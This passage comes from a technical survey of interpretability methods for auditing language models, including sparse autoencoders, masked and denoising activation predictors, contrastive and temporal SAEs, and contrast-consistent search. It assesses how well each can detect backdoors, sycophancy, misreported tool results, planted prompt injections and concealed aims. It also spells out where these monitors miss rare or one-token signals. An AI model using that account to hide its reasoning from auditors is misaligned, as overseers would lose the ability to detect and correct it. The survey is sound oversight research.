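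The nesting does not help with rare features and may make the problem worse, since an entry in the first group reduces all five error terms while an entry in the last group reduces only one. It also does not guarantee that another training run will produce the same useful features, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Are the features any use?

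In 2025 several groups compared SAE features with simpler tools, and the simpler tools mostly did better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Peng and colleagues cite, made the comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, the researchers trained one probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on the feature strengths from an SAE. The SAE probes had no overall advantage, even when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. They did better on some datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. The follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a stronger method to compare them with.

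In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did better, so the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Using the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods beat SAE features at detecting 500 concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAE features at making a model write about a chosen concept.

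In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on each SAE feature's highest strength anywhere in a passage. On a version of ChatGPT-4o, these probes did outperform probes on raw activations. When extra compute is available, however, Tillman and Mossing recommend asking the model about the concept and probing the activations that follow. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that SAEs did well when a probe could use many tokens, but they matched those results without SAEs.

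Peng and colleagues accept the negative results because all of these tests involved concepts named in advance. An SAE computes its feature strengths from the activation, so they can't contain more information than the activation does, and a probe trained with labels can search for the best direction itself. They recommend using SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead, which tolerates unreliable features better than detection does. If a deception feature stays inactive on some deceptive examples, a detector built on it will miss them, but an auditor who only gets the idea of looking for deception from the feature can test that idea by other means.

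Some evidence supports this reply. The same five researchers had used SAEs to suggest which qualities of a news headline predict how many people click on it. This produced more statistically significant suggestions than using topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found the suggestions more helpful. Peng and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. After the model finished a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before it had written any of the second line. Changing the features confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

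Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closest to an audit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of an SAE's features fired in each. When they compared answers from several models, this method found larger differences than asking a language model to describe the differences, and used between an eighth and a half as many tokens. They found, for example, that Grok-4 asks for or offers clarification of ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models.

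Jiang and colleagues also hid ten documents with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model given the same documents found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the documents. The researchers also applied the SAE method to the training data of another model, Tulu-3, and found a quirk they had not known to look for. Tulu-3 writes "I hope it is correct" when given maths questions in a particular format.

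These are real discoveries, but they all concern patterns visible in text. The experiments applied the SAE to Llama's activations on each document, whichever model had written it, so they don't show that an SAE can find something a model represents but never expresses. The hidden documents also made up one in a hundred documents, which is far more common than a feature that fires on one token in ten million. The rhyme study does concern a model's unstated plans, but nobody had trained the model to conceal them.

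Candidate concepts can also come from the model's own feed-forward networks, without an SAE. Each transformer layer contains one of these networks, and each of its internal units adds its own direction to the residual stream. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues treated those units as SAE features and ran standard tests on both in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, probes that used only a few features scored 0.846 with the SAE and 0.827 with the model's own units. The absorption score was 0.087 for the SAE and close to zero for the units. People who examined the features by hand found meaningful concepts about as easily in one set as in the other. The headline and document studies compared SAEs with topic models and language models, so they support using automatic lists of features but don't show that an auditor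 has to train an SAE to get one.

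## Predicting masked or noised activations

A sparse autoencoder receives the whole activation it has to reconstruct, whereas a masked autoencoder receives only part of the data and has to predict the rest, which it can do only by learning how the parts depend on one another. Masked autoencoding is best known from text, and *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) traces it to BERT, a 2019 language model. BERT's developers replaced some tokens in each passage with a mask symbol and others with random tokens, then trained the model to recover the original.

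An auditor could do the same with activations. Let $x$ be a set of recorded activations and $m$ a mask of the same shape, with 1 for each number the network may use and 0 for each hidden one. The network $g$ learns to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(1-m)\odot\big(x - g(m\odot x,\,m)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so only the hidden numbers count. The trained network could be useful in two ways. Its internal units might correspond to concepts, as an SAE's entries do, and a large prediction error might mean that the target model is processing an input abnormally.

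There is very little evidence about either use. Nobody appears to have published a masked autoencoder trained directly on a language model's activations, so the case for one rests on arithmetic, a few related methods and work with brain recordings.

### An unusual combination of ordinary values

Take two coordinates of an activation, each standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho = 0.9$. The network sees the first coordinate, $x_1 = 2$, and has to predict the second. The best prediction and its standard deviation are

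$$\rho\,x_1 = 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8, \qquad \sqrt{1-\rho^2} = \sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44.$$

If the second coordinate is $-2$, it lies 3.8 below the prediction, which is 8.7 standard deviations. A check on one coordinate at a time would miss the problem, because neither value is unusual by itself. Each coordinate is at least 2 away from zero on about one token in 22.

Some flaws could appear as very rare combinations of values that are each within their usual range. Suppose the first coordinate tracks whether the user has made a mistake and the second tracks whether the model is about to point it out. If the model normally corrects people but flatters one kind of user, a user mistake that the model isn't about to point out could be such a combination.

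This example doesn't need a neural network, because the surprise depends only on a correlation, and simpler scores such as the Mahalanobis distance already use correlations. Training a predictor is useful only if activations have structure that correlations miss. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found such structure in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They drew fake activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariances as real ones, then measured how much each vector's length changed as it passed through the model's layers. Real activations generally grew slightly, while the fakes tended to shrink at many layers. Using only this change in length at the best layer, they could separate real from fake activations with an AUROC of 0.965 on Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 on OLMo 3 7B. The test relied on the target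 model's own layers to expose the difference, so it doesn't show whether a masked predictor would learn it.

### What to hide

The simplest mask hides some coordinates of a single activation. The trouble is that a concept's direction usually spreads over many coordinates, so enough of it remains visible. Suppose a direction has entries of equal size in all $d$ coordinates, and everything else in the activation acts as independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. From $v$ visible coordinates, a network can estimate the concept's strength with a standard error of

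$$\sigma\sqrt{d/v}.$$

Hiding half the coordinates makes the estimate only 41% less precise, and the network can fill in the gaps with little more than averaging. Hiding 99% makes it ten times less precise. Real activations are messier, but the calculation suggests that the network would learn very little from a light mask.

A second problem is that massive activations can dominate the loss. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found massive activations in 20 of 24 open models. Standardising each coordinate keeps them from dominating, but may shrink ordinary variation too much. If a coordinate is 1,000 on one token in a thousand and varies by about 1 elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 32. Standardising then shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.03, so predicting it barely reduces the loss. Dropping the extreme tokens before standardising is safer.

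The auditor could instead hide all the activations at certain tokens. If the activations at later tokens stay visible, the network has another shortcut, because attention has already copied information from the hidden tokens into them. Showing only the earlier tokens removes this shortcut. But a language model usually picks each new token partly at random, so some of the prediction error then comes from chance rather than a flaw.

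*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) came closest to this design. It trained networks to predict Qwen3.5-9B's average activations over each answer at one layer, using only the activations on the prompt. The training data had 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each. Two of the four types of predictor output a distribution over possible averages, to account for randomness in the sampled answers. With few prompts, a linear predictor gave the most accurate single prediction, but nonlinear ones overtook it as the data grew.

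The forecasts kept some information about bad behaviour. He and Jiralerspong used labels to train probes on real answer activations to detect four groups of behaviours, including deception, and then applied the probes to forecasts from predictors trained without labels. With one of the nonlinear predictors, this worked better than a probe trained directly on the prompt's activations in all four groups, though sometimes only slightly.

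Two other results are less encouraging for an auditor. The forecast distributions were too wide, with 1.3 to 2 times the variance of the real answers. Doubling the variance in the two-coordinate example would cut the surprise from 8.7 standard deviations to 6.2. Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also predicted Qwen3.5-9B's answers nearly as well as Qwen3.5-9B's own activations did. Much of what the predictors learned is therefore probably about the prompt, which any capable model represents, but an auditor wants to know what is specific to the target model.

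Hiding a whole layer gives the network the easiest shortcut. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream differ by only one update, so the network can predict the hidden layer by copying a neighbour. If the update is a tenth as long as the vector it is added to, and at right angles to it, copying explains about 99% of the variance. Averaging the layers on either side would halve the remaining error. The network would score very well without learning anything about what the layer does.

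The remedy is to predict the update itself:

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is a typical size for updates at that layer. *TMT* (2026) uses this target to look for backdoors, which are planted triggers for bad behaviour, in models that control robots from images and instructions. Its predictor trains only on runs known to be clean, and a large error on a later run counts as a warning.

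Even this task could become too easy, because the update is a fixed function of the activations at the layer below. A predictor that received all of those activations and learned the function perfectly would have no error on any input, including one that set off a backdoor. High error works as a warning only if the predictor has learned the layer's behaviour on normal inputs and fails on others, so improving the predictor could make it worse at detecting backdoors.

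### Masks in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have compared masks more directly. In *Towards a “universal translator” for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 26,376 neurons in 39 mice. Their masks hid future time steps, random neurons, or neurons in a chosen brain region. Using data from one recording session, they trained a separate network with each mask and scored its predictions in bits per spike. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means the predictions were worse than assuming that each neuron always fires at its average rate.

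The network trained on hidden neurons scored 1.04 at predicting a missing neuron but $-0.21$ at predicting future activity. The network trained on hidden future steps scored 0.44 and 0.48 on the same two tasks. When the researchers alternated between the masks during training and told the network which one was in use, it scored 0.98 and 0.57. It also did far better than most of the single-mask networks at predicting a neuron from others in the same region. If activations behave similarly, an auditor who hides only coordinates will learn little about how one token or layer affects another.

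Masked training can also capture information without labels. In *Masked Autoencoders Learn Perception-Relevant Representations from Resting State Neural Data*, Kovalev, Lozano and colleagues (2026) trained a masked autoencoder on 14.6 hours of spontaneous activity from the visual cortex of a blind participant. They froze the network and fitted a simple classifier on its internal representation to decode what the participant perceived when the researchers stimulated the cortex. The classifier was right 84.1% of the time on a general task and 64.0% of the time on a harder one near the threshold of perception. However, a language model's activations differ from brain recordings in many ways, and an auditor has no equivalent of the participant's report with which to train the classifier.

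### Masking the text before training an SAE

*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) also uses masking, but to improve SAEs. The researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in each text with "..." before running the language model, then trained a Matryoshka SAE on the resulting activations. The masking is meant to break up words that usually occur together, since such pairings encourage feature absorption. This isn't masked autoencoding, because the SAE still receives every activation in full and predicts nothing hidden.

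The effects were small and mixed. On a scale where 100 means no absorption, masking raised the score from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B when the SAEs used 20 entries per token. With 80 entries, the Gemma score fell from 99.0 to 97.3. The share of variance explained dropped by about a percentage point on Pythia at 20 entries and rose by about the same amount at 160. Probes that used a few SAE features improved in some settings and got slightly worse in others.

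Masking also improved probes' performance on data unlike their training data, by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma, but probes on the raw activations still did better. Heavier masking reduced absorption further but made reconstruction worse. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Masking adds almost no overhead, but switching from an ordinary SAE to a Matryoshka one affected absorption much more.

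### From masks to noise

An auditor can also add a chosen amount of noise to an activation, which partially hides all of its numbers instead of completely hiding some of them. The Generative Latent Prior (GLP) of Luo and colleagues, trained on the billion Llama activations described earlier, uses noise in this way. It is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps.

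In training, the researchers standardise an activation $z_0$, draw a vector $\epsilon$ of random noise, choose an amount $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

At $t=0$ nothing is hidden and at $t=1$ everything is. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and has to predict the direction from the activation to the noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat u(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0)\big\|^2.$$

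This is called flow matching. A correct prediction of the direction $\epsilon - z_0$ recovers the original activation exactly, because $z_0 = z_t - t(\epsilon - z_0)$.

The two-coordinate example shows how this resembles masking. With $t = 0.5$, the best possible denoiser turns the ordinary pair $(2, 2)$ into $(1.31, 1.31)$ on average over the noise. It turns the unusual pair $(2, -2)$ into $(0.18, -0.18)$, nearly erasing it, because such a combination is more likely to come from noise than from a real activation. The expected squared error is about 1.4 for $(2, 2)$ and 7.0 for $(2, -2)$, compared with an average of 0.75 over all pairs. The denoiser's error can therefore reveal a broken correlation without anyone choosing which coordinate to hide.

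GLP treats each token separately, as most SAEs do, so it can't learn relations between tokens. It is also large. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, Luo and colleagues trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion, and the longest run took 5.6 days on one GPU. Across these sizes, the loss fell predictably with the computing power $C$ used in training, measured in arithmetic operations:

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}.$$

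The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss that would remain however long training continued, because noise permanently destroys some information. Each 60-fold increase in training compute halves the gap between the loss and this constant. Training the largest GLP took about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so its loss on this curve is about 0.24 above the constant.

### What the Generative Latent Prior learned

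Luo and colleagues compared a GLP with an existing SAE for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Measure | SAE | GLP | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance from real activations (lower is better) | 6.91 | 5.93 | 2.60 between two sets of real activations |
| Rise in the model's next-token loss (lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.051 | 0 with the original activations |
| Mean AUROC of probes using one unit | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.82 for the model's own feed-forward units |
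| Mean AUROC of probes using all units | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 for raw activations |

The Fréchet distance measures how far apart two sets of vectors are, using only their means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

GLP had the harder task, since it generated activations from pure noise while the SAE started from real ones. On the smaller Llama model, the best GLP's activations were at a distance of 0.53 from real ones, compared with 1.99 for the SAE's and 0.22 between sets of real activations. But this distance compares only means and covariances. The fake activations that Finlayson and colleagues easily told apart from real ones would also have a distance near zero, so a low distance is no evidence that GLP has learned anything beyond correlations.

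For the second measure, the researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how much its next-token prediction loss increased. GLP restored activations that were half noise, and its reconstructions increased the loss about a quarter as much as the SAE's. This is better evidence that GLP preserves what the model uses, but the two networks worked from different information. The SAE had to reconstruct each activation from a small number of active entries, while GLP received a noisy version of all 4,096 coordinates. The same GLP also worked fairly well on the instruction-tuned version of the model, with a loss increase of 0.086.

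The probing results are better evidence on whether GLP's units are readable. Luo and colleagues used the 113 classification tasks on which SAEs had earlier failed to outperform ordinary probes. For each task, they used labelled examples to find the single unit that best predicted the answer. GLP's units did best on both Llama models, and they kept improving with more training compute. The best unit for recognising baseball players had an AUROC of 0.99, and the web passages that activated it most were about baseball.

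When a probe could use every unit, GLP only tied with the raw activations. It had gathered information already in the activations into fewer units. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tested this explanation on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. In the smaller of two versions, a single GLP unit beat the best SAE feature on 104 of 110 biological concepts, but a probe on 20 SAE features matched the GLP unit on 94 of those 104. In the larger version, the 20-feature probe matched the GLP unit on 101 of 105.

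Concentration could still help an auditor, who has to read units one at a time and would rather find a concept in one unit than spread across 20. But the Llama GLP has 98,304 units, and these experiments used labels to choose among them. Nobody has shown that an auditor could find an unknown flaw by reading them. GLP also minimises average squared error, so it neglects rare concepts for the same reason that SAEs do.

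### High loss as an alarm

A denoiser trained mostly on normal activations should be bad at restoring rare ones, which could be an advantage for detecting them. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss might flag unusual activations, but they leave this to future work, and no one appears to have published a test on a language model since.

The closest test is Hinjos and Urcelay's protein work. They pushed real activations towards higher hydrophobicity, a measure of how strongly a protein repels water, while keeping each activation's length fixed. GLP's average loss rose steadily with the size of the push, from 0.869 with no change to 1.743 at the strongest, and one pass of denoising brought it back to 0.944. The loss therefore responds when someone moves activations out of their usual range. However, the strongest push turned an activation by roughly 33 degrees, and a model that misbehaves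 on its own might produce a much subtler change. An auditor also can't tell from an average how often normal inputs would be flagged.

A denoising loss doesn't reliably measure how probable an activation is. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that flow matching learns the average direction from data to noise, which doesn't guarantee an accurate probability near any particular point. An unusual activation can also be easy to restore. Suppose the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At $t=0.5$, the best denoiser restores an activation of all zeros with half the usual squared error, even though in thousands of dimensions real activations would almost never come near zero. An auditor who flagged only high losses would miss it. *FlowGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on energy systems, similarly warns that researchers have to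 check, for each model and dataset, whether anomalies get high or low likelihoods.

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies language-model activations using reconstruction error from a flow-matching model. The model reconstructs each activation under several text descriptions, such as toxic and non-toxic, and picks the description that gives the smallest error. But it was trained on activations paired with descriptions, many of them based on human labels, and somebody has to supply the candidate descriptions, so it can't detect a flaw that nobody has named.

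Results from a different type of generative model suggest that such an alarm would catch obvious anomalies first. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors based on variational autoencoders, which compress an activation into a short, noisy code and then rebuild it. On language models with a simple backdoor trigger, the detectors reached an AUROC above 0.94 once the models had learned the backdoor well. They did little better than guessing on a harder backdoor, which the models had also learned well.

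## Contrastive learning on activations

The objectives so far reward a network for reconstructing or predicting activations, so it learns whatever reduces the average error, including a lot about particular words and formatting. In contrastive learning, the network instead receives pairs of activations that have something in common and learns to tell which activations belong together. The loss doesn't reward keeping information that doesn't help with this matching, so an auditor can choose what the network ignores by choosing the pairs.

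### The InfoNCE loss

The most common contrastive loss is InfoNCE. Suppose a batch holds $N$ pairs. The network turns one member of pair $i$ into a vector $z_i$ and the other into $z_i^+$. The loss compares vectors by their cosine similarity $s$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(s(z_i, z_j^+)/\tau\big)}.$$

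The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner from all $N$ candidates when more similar candidates are more likely to be picked. The other $N-1$ candidates are the negatives. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity changes this probability.

Suppose there are three candidates, with similarity 0.9 for the true partner and 0.1 and 0 for the two negatives. At $\tau = 1$, the exponentials are 2.46, 1.11 and 1, so the probability of the true partner is $2.46/4.56 = 0.54$ and the loss is 0.62. At $\tau = 0.1$, the exponentials are 8,103, 2.7 and 1, and the loss is 0.0005. This example adds almost nothing to the loss at the low temperature, so training concentrates on cases where a negative is nearly as similar as the partner.

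Temperature matters even more for a sparse autoencoder because its feature strengths are never negative, so the similarities lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 candidates, random guessing gives a loss of $\log 1{,}000 = 6.9$. A perfect code, with similarity 1 to the partner and 0 to everything else, still has a loss of 5.9 at $\tau = 1$, but 0.04 at $\tau = 0.1$.

### Why the loss needs negatives

A loss that only pulled partners together would allow collapse, in which the network outputs the same vector for every activation. All the pairs would match perfectly, but the output would contain no information. InfoNCE prevents this because identical outputs make every candidate equally likely, which gives a loss of $\log N$, the same as for guessing.

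Negatives discourage the network from representing a property that all inputs share, because such a property doesn't help to pick out the true partner. Suppose the perfect code above gains a second, equally strong feature that is active on every input. Similarity to each negative rises from 0 to 0.5, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the loss rises from 0.04 to 2.05. If the organism trained to please reward models represented that aim equally strongly in all its replies, a purely contrastive network would tend to leave the aim out. Mixing in activations from other models would make the aim informative again, but the network could also tell the models apart by any other difference between them.

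### Choosing the pairs

The network keeps what partners share and negatives lack. Four ways of pairing activations would therefore produce quite different representations:

| Positive pair | What the partners share | What training discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent tokens | Topic, style, often the current phrase | Anything present at only one token |
| Distant tokens of one document | Topic and other traits of the document | Local grammar, short digressions |
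| A passage and its paraphrase | Meaning | Exact wording, including trigger phrases |
| One input in two models | The content of the input | Whatever only one model represents |

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) compares near and more distant token pairs. The method normally pairs each token with the one before it. Pairing it instead with a random earlier token fewer than 25 positions back made probes 11 percentage points better at identifying which text a token came from, but 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech and 2 points worse at identifying the text's subject.

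Pairing texts with their paraphrases reduces the emphasis on particular words, but it can hide a backdoor that responds to one exact phrase. The backdoor would be active in the original and inactive in the paraphrase, so training would discard the model's reaction as noise. Pairing the target model's activations with those of its version before fine-tuning has a similar drawback. The shared representation captures what fine-tuning did not change, so an auditor would have to look for a flaw that fine-tuning introduced in the information this representation leaves out.

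### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues added a contrastive loss to an SAE, assuming that meaning lasts across neighbouring tokens while grammar changes quickly. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, but a feature for a capitalised first word should fire once.

Their Temporal SAE reserves the first 20% of its features for high-level content and leaves the other 80% for low-level detail. Let $\hat h_t^{\text{high}}$ be the reconstruction from the high-level features alone and $\hat h_t$ the reconstruction from all of them. Apart from a small term for reviving dead features, the loss for a token is

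$$L = \|h_t - \hat h_t^{\text{high}}\|^2 + \|h_t - \hat h_t\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{contrast}}.$$

The two reconstruction terms form a Matryoshka loss with two groups. $L_{\text{contrast}}$ is InfoNCE on the strengths of the high-level features at tokens $t$ and $t-1$, with negatives from other pairs in the batch. It is computed in both directions, matching the current token to the previous one and the previous token to the current one. The researchers set $\alpha = 1$ and used no temperature (equivalent to $\tau = 1$). The low-level features have no contrastive term and are trained only to reconstruct what the high-level features miss.

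They trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. To see what the features had learned, they used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and trained probes to predict three things about each token:

- its question's subject, such as European history, as a measure of meaning
- which question it came from, as a measure of context
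- its part of speech, as a measure of syntax

Probes for meaning and context did clearly better on Temporal SAE features than on BatchTopK or Matryoshka features, with little or no loss on syntax. The Temporal SAE's high-level features contained more information about meaning and context than its low-level features, while both groups contained information about syntax. In the Matryoshka SAE, nearly all the information the probes could use was in the first group of features.

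The result on meaning is more informative than the result on context. Training never used the subject labels, but it did reward the SAE for matching pairs of tokens almost exactly like those from the same question. Negatives contributed to both results. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced InfoNCE on Pythia with the squared distance between neighbouring codes, which has no negatives, accuracy fell by 7 points on meaning and 10 on context. The features did not collapse, probably because they still had to reconstruct activations.

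The contrastive term reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as the Matryoshka SAE and one point less than BatchTopK. A larger weight on the term can reduce reconstruction quality further. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that setting both the weight and the temperature meant trading off reconstruction against feature stability from frame to frame.

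### A case study on safety data

Bhalla and colleagues also used the Temporal SAE to examine a dataset Anthropic published for training models to be helpful and harmless. Each entry contains two replies and records which one a human rater preferred. For 1,000 entries about harmful requests, they averaged each feature over each reply and looked for features that were stronger in the rejected replies.

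Some of these features concerned crime, violence and social etiquette, as one would expect. Others seemed irrelevant, such as "transition words and phrases", "legal and formal language" and "quotes and speech". The researchers read the examples and found that these features reflected length. Rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens and preferred ones 37.8. Raters often had to choose between a long, harmful reply that answered the request and a short one that was useless or incoherent, and they consistently chose the short one. For example, when a user asked why Detroit was so dirty, raters preferred a reply that only asked the question back to one that discussed industrial pollution.

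A model trained on such data could learn that short, evasive replies earn high scores, which an auditor would find useful to know. A Matryoshka SAE produced less relevant features, including one for bicycle parts. However, the Temporal SAE feature with the largest difference was "varied text concepts", which reveals nothing, and counting tokens would also have exposed the length bias. The comparison used the raters' choices too, so it was not entirely label-free. It shows that the features can help an auditor decide what to check in a dataset, but the pattern was visible in the text and nobody had tried to hide it.

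### Independent comparisons

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) retrained Temporal SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* and reproduced the original smoothness scores on Gemma but not on Pythia. Like Bhalla and colleagues, they measured smoothness by the largest jump in a feature's strength between neighbouring tokens relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores mean smoother features. On Gemma, both papers reported 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones. On Pythia, the original paper reported 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for low-level ones, but the retrained SAE scored 0.18 and 0.11, so its low-level features were smoother.

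They also measured how long the signal along a feature's direction lasts after the feature fires, and this didn't clearly separate the two groups of features. The 20/80 split therefore doesn't guarantee that lasting content ends up in the features reserved for it.

Their alternative needs neither pairs nor a fixed split. A Persistent SAE gives every feature $j$ a memory $m_j$, which it updates at each token from the feature's current strength $a_j$:

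$$m_j(t) = \lambda_j\, m_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t).$$

The SAE learns each $\lambda_j$ as it learns to reconstruct activations from the memories. A feature whose past helps reconstruct later activations gets a high $\lambda_j$ and changes slowly.

The researchers joined sentences on four subjects into one test sequence, then compared how similar tokens were within a subject and across subjects. The gap was 0.57 for the memories of the slowest 1% of features and 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level group. But it was 0.03 for the same slow features' strengths at each token, before accumulation. Most of the advantage in this one sequence therefore came from averaging over time, which the Temporal SAE doesn't do.

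Wang and colleagues trained a Temporal SAE on Qwen3.5-9B, with $\tau = 0.1$, to compare with chunk-level SAEs. It did best of the single-token SAEs on their original reasoning passages, but did badly once they separated the reasoning from its usual cue words. They averaged the detection rate on passages with only the reasoning and the rejection rate on passages with only the cue words, and the Temporal SAE scored 25.9%, compared with 46.6% for a plain BatchTopK SAE. Its share of features that represented a meaning was also no larger. Smoother features are evidently not always more abstract, and in this test they depended more on surface wording.

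*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) came closer to auditing by applying one Temporal SAE to a model at successive stages of reinforcement learning on maths problems. Training on easy problems strengthened features for answering directly and weakened those for deliberate reasoning. An auditor could track unwanted tendencies in the same way, though this use doesn't show that a Temporal SAE works better than an ordinary one.

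### Events that last one token

A smoothness objective is poorly suited to a signal that appears at a single token, such as a model's awareness that it is misreporting a tool's result. Suppose a high-level feature for the topic has strength 1 throughout a passage, and a second one for misreporting also fires at strength 1 at one token. The similarity between that token and each neighbour falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. With 1,000 candidates, $\tau = 0.1$ and no similarity to the negatives, the loss on each of these two pairs rises from 0.04 to 0.61.

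The SAE can avoid this penalty by representing misreporting only in its low-level features. But the high-level features also have to reconstruct the token by themselves, and they would do so better if one of them represented misreporting. Training can still remove real changes. At a high contrastive weight, the features of one of Dokme and Vishwanath's SAEs were steadier across video frames than the activations they were supposed to describe. The correlation between consecutive frames was 0.462 for the SAE's features and 0.435 for the raw activations of DINOv2, the image model that had processed the frames.

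Der and colleagues also question the assumption that meaning varies smoothly. They observe that a single-token SAE's concept features often fire at scattered positions in a text. An auditor who reads only the high-level group might therefore miss longer-lasting concepts too, if the model represents them intermittently.

A signal that lasts only one token could still appear in the low-level features, because training does not penalise them for changing abruptly. An auditor should therefore read these too, even though they outnumber the high-level features four to one and most concern grammar or particular words. Rare signals are still a problem, because the low-level features are also trained to minimise average reconstruction error.

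The event could also leave a lasting trace, since later tokens can copy information from it through attention, and a smooth feature could represent that trace. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik tested something similar using records of an AI agent that read malicious instructions planted in emails or web pages. They included only failed attacks, so that no harmful action would reveal the attack. They ran Gemma 2 2B on the records, trained probes on its activations at the end of the planted text, and then applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later.

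Fast Persistent SAE features and ordinary SAE features detected the instructions best at first, but their accuracy later fell towards chance, while the slow features kept more of the signal. However, a slow memory would barely register a single-token event. With $\lambda = 0.99$, it takes in only 1% of the event's strength, although half of that remains after 69 tokens. One of the slow features listed for Gemma has $\lambda = 0.918$ and loses half its memory about every 8 tokens, so it could retain a signal over 350 tokens only by firing again. The planted instructions were also visible text many tokens long, and the probes needed labels, so a brief, unstated thought would be harder to detect.

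### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier method built its pairs from statements and their negations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model one text $x^+$ that answered "Yes" and another $x^-$ that answered "No". They recorded the activations and subtracted the average of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect the word "Yes". Then they trained a linear probe to output a probability $p$ that each text was true, using the loss

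$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, a form of collapse. The confidence term prevents this by requiring one of the probabilities to be close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

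CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead a model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. This looked like evidence that CCS could find correct answers in a model's activations even when the model wrote wrong ones. However, the loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

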